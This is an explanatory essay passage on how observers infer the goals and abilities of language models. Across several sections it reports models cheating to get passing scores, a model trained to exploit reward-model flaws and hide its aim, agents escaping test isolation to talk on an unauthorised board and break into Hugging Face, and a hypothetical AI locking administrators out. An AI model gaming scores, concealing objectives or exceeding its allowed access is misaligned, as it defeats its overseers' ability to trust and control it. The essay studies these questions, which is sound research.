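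Everitt and colleagues first tested a model's ability by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the larger task. If the towers average 15 centimetres with random choices, 17 in the simulation and 16 with the model's actual choices, its goal-directedness is one half. A model that measures badly even when measuring is its only task can still score 1, because the formula compares its performance with what its own ability would allow.

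All the models measured less in the larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering because those models often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects more than the details of one task.

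A low score could also arise because developers trained these models to keep their answers short. A model with the goals of building a tall tower and answering briefly would stop measuring early without wasting any of its abilities. The formula would count this as a lack of effort because the observer left out the second goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem by first testing an agent's abilities and then changing its surroundings. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Testing it only on the original task would not have revealed this weakness.

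### Systematic and scattered errors

The pattern of a model's failures may also indicate whether it is pursuing some other goal. If a darts player misses the bullseye but always hits the same spot, she may be aiming there. If her darts land all over the board, she probably has poor aim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models by having them attempt the same task many times.

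A model's average squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance. The *bias* is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and the *variance* is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

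The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. The effect of model size depended on the task, and the larger models were more incoherent in several cases. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Neither systematic nor random error shows whether a model has a goal. A model that always says Denver is the third-largest city makes a systematic error without pursuing a goal. A model with several preference orderings could pursue a definite goal on each attempt and still give inconsistent answers. If a model has a goal that the task doesn't measure, its answers may vary at random even though it achieves that goal every time.

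### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's power by its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model sometimes cheated to get a passing score. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discards the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

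Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in four attempts, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the attempts with cheating are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first scoring method and within it under the other two.

The first figure measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol achieves what the testers wanted, and the last measures how well it obtains a passing score. They differ by a factor of at least 24. As with Yudkowsky's bits, the measured power depends on the preferences the observer attributes to the system.

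Discarding the runs in which a model cheats can make the model look more capable than it is. If it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do honestly, discarding those runs removes many of its failures.

An employer who wants a working program should look at the lowest figure, while someone worried about what the model could do to get a high score has more reason to look at the highest. An experimenter could test which goal describes the model better by telling it that cheating will not count and seeing whether it stops. If it still cheats when it thinks the scorer won't notice, "it wants a passing score" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants to do the task".

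### A concealed objective

GPT-5.6 Sol's testers could at least see that it cheated. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model with an aim that was much harder to see, to test whether others would find it. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second program that scores their answers. The researchers taught a language model about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others on the list that it hadn't been trained to exploit. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

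Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. The successful teams used evidence that included the model's answers, patterns of activity inside it and the training documents that described the flaws.

Bennett's unity condition helps explain why it was so difficult to infer the model's hidden aim from conversation alone. An observer might notice chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong and an equally strange habit in a poem. The hypothesis that the model wants to please reward models would unite these episodes, but only for someone who knows what reward models supposedly like, which the training documents listed. Without that list, the observer would have to describe each oddity separately, and supposing a hidden aim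 would not simplify her account.

This was one team's failure with one model, so it doesn't prove conversation can never be enough. The successes also didn't test everyday conditions, because the teams knew there was something to find.

### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their computer security skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which would be the obvious guess.

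The break-in alone could hardly show which motive the agents had, since either would have given them a reason to get in. METR also had evidence of how the agents reasoned and worked together. About 1,200 agents that the test was supposed to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. A message about how the scorer assigns points would be evidence for one motive over the other.

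An agent's written reasoning can misrepresent its motives, just as the shoppers who chose stockings by position gave the wrong reasons for their choices. But the agents wrote their messages to one another while working, rather than to an interviewer afterwards, and an observer can compare those messages with what the agents did next.

METR was also explaining an event that had already happened, which is easier than predicting one. But the two motives would lead to different behaviour in future tests. In a sealed copy of the test, experimenters could put the answers in one place and the scorer's program in another, and see which the agents tried to access. Even if they chose the scorer, they might want to understand it only to get a higher score.

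It is also uncertain whose motive this was. About 700 of the agents joined the attack and about 500 did not. An observer who attributes one goal to the whole group has to explain why so many stayed out. Attributing a goal to each agent avoids that problem, but the observer then has to explain how hundreds came to act together.

### Characters and the model that plays them

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that a conversation with a language model is best understood as a conversation with a character it is playing. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. Unlike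 a person playing honestly, who would choose an object at the start, the model never commits to one.

Preferences may work in the same way. The training text contains many characters who want different things, and the conversation so far narrows down which of them the model is playing. On this view, inferring the model's own preferences from what it says is like inferring from an actor's performance as Macbeth that he wants to kill Duncan.

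Some of Mazeika's results fit this reading well. The same model could produce very different preference orderings depending on which American politician it answered as. Its utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Marks and colleagues likewise found that their model revealed more about its hidden objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation than when it answered as the assistant.

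An observer can accept all this and still use the method by attributing preferences to a character instead of to the model. Developers train most models to play one character, the assistant, in nearly every conversation. Wang's 20 models were all playing something like it, and they had very similar preferences about which kinds of question to answer. One preference ordering for the assistant can therefore cover many conversations, and the observer needs another only when something changes the character. She also has to predict when that will happen, which she would not have to do with a single fixed ordering.

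A model that is only playing a role can still cause harm. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that a system playing a character who fights to survive could do real damage if it can send emails or spend money.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a more general objection, which would apply to characters as well as models. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model the observer has chosen for it.

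One of their reasons is that a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. The same questions apply to an AI that prevents people from gaining administrator access to its server. Each added detail makes a slightly different goal, and most behaviour fits many of these goals.

Inferring goals and abilities is also harder when there is more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to finish. The same problem arises with language models that exchange messages, because they constantly react to one another.

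Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a model doesn't solve the problem either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance.

That experiment is weak evidence about language models, because the small networks only sorted points into classes and the program used their fixed weights, not their activity while they ran. Mazeika and colleagues predicted the utilities of outcomes from a model's activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the activity contains some information about the model's preferences, but doesn't prove that the activity guides what the model does.

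The argument from specificity is stronger, and METR's three figures support part of it. How capable GPT-5.6 Sol is has no single answer until someone defines success. After that, the observer can't choose the result, because how often the model passes without cheating, for example, is a fact about the model and the tasks. Dennett took the same view of the intentional stance.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, but they would rather place agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without first deciding what the agents want. An experimenter who does this still has to choose what to simulate and record, and a guess about the agent's goals can guide those choices. If she suspects that an agent might try to keep its administrators out, for example, she can give the simulated server a lock and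 check whether anyone has changed it.
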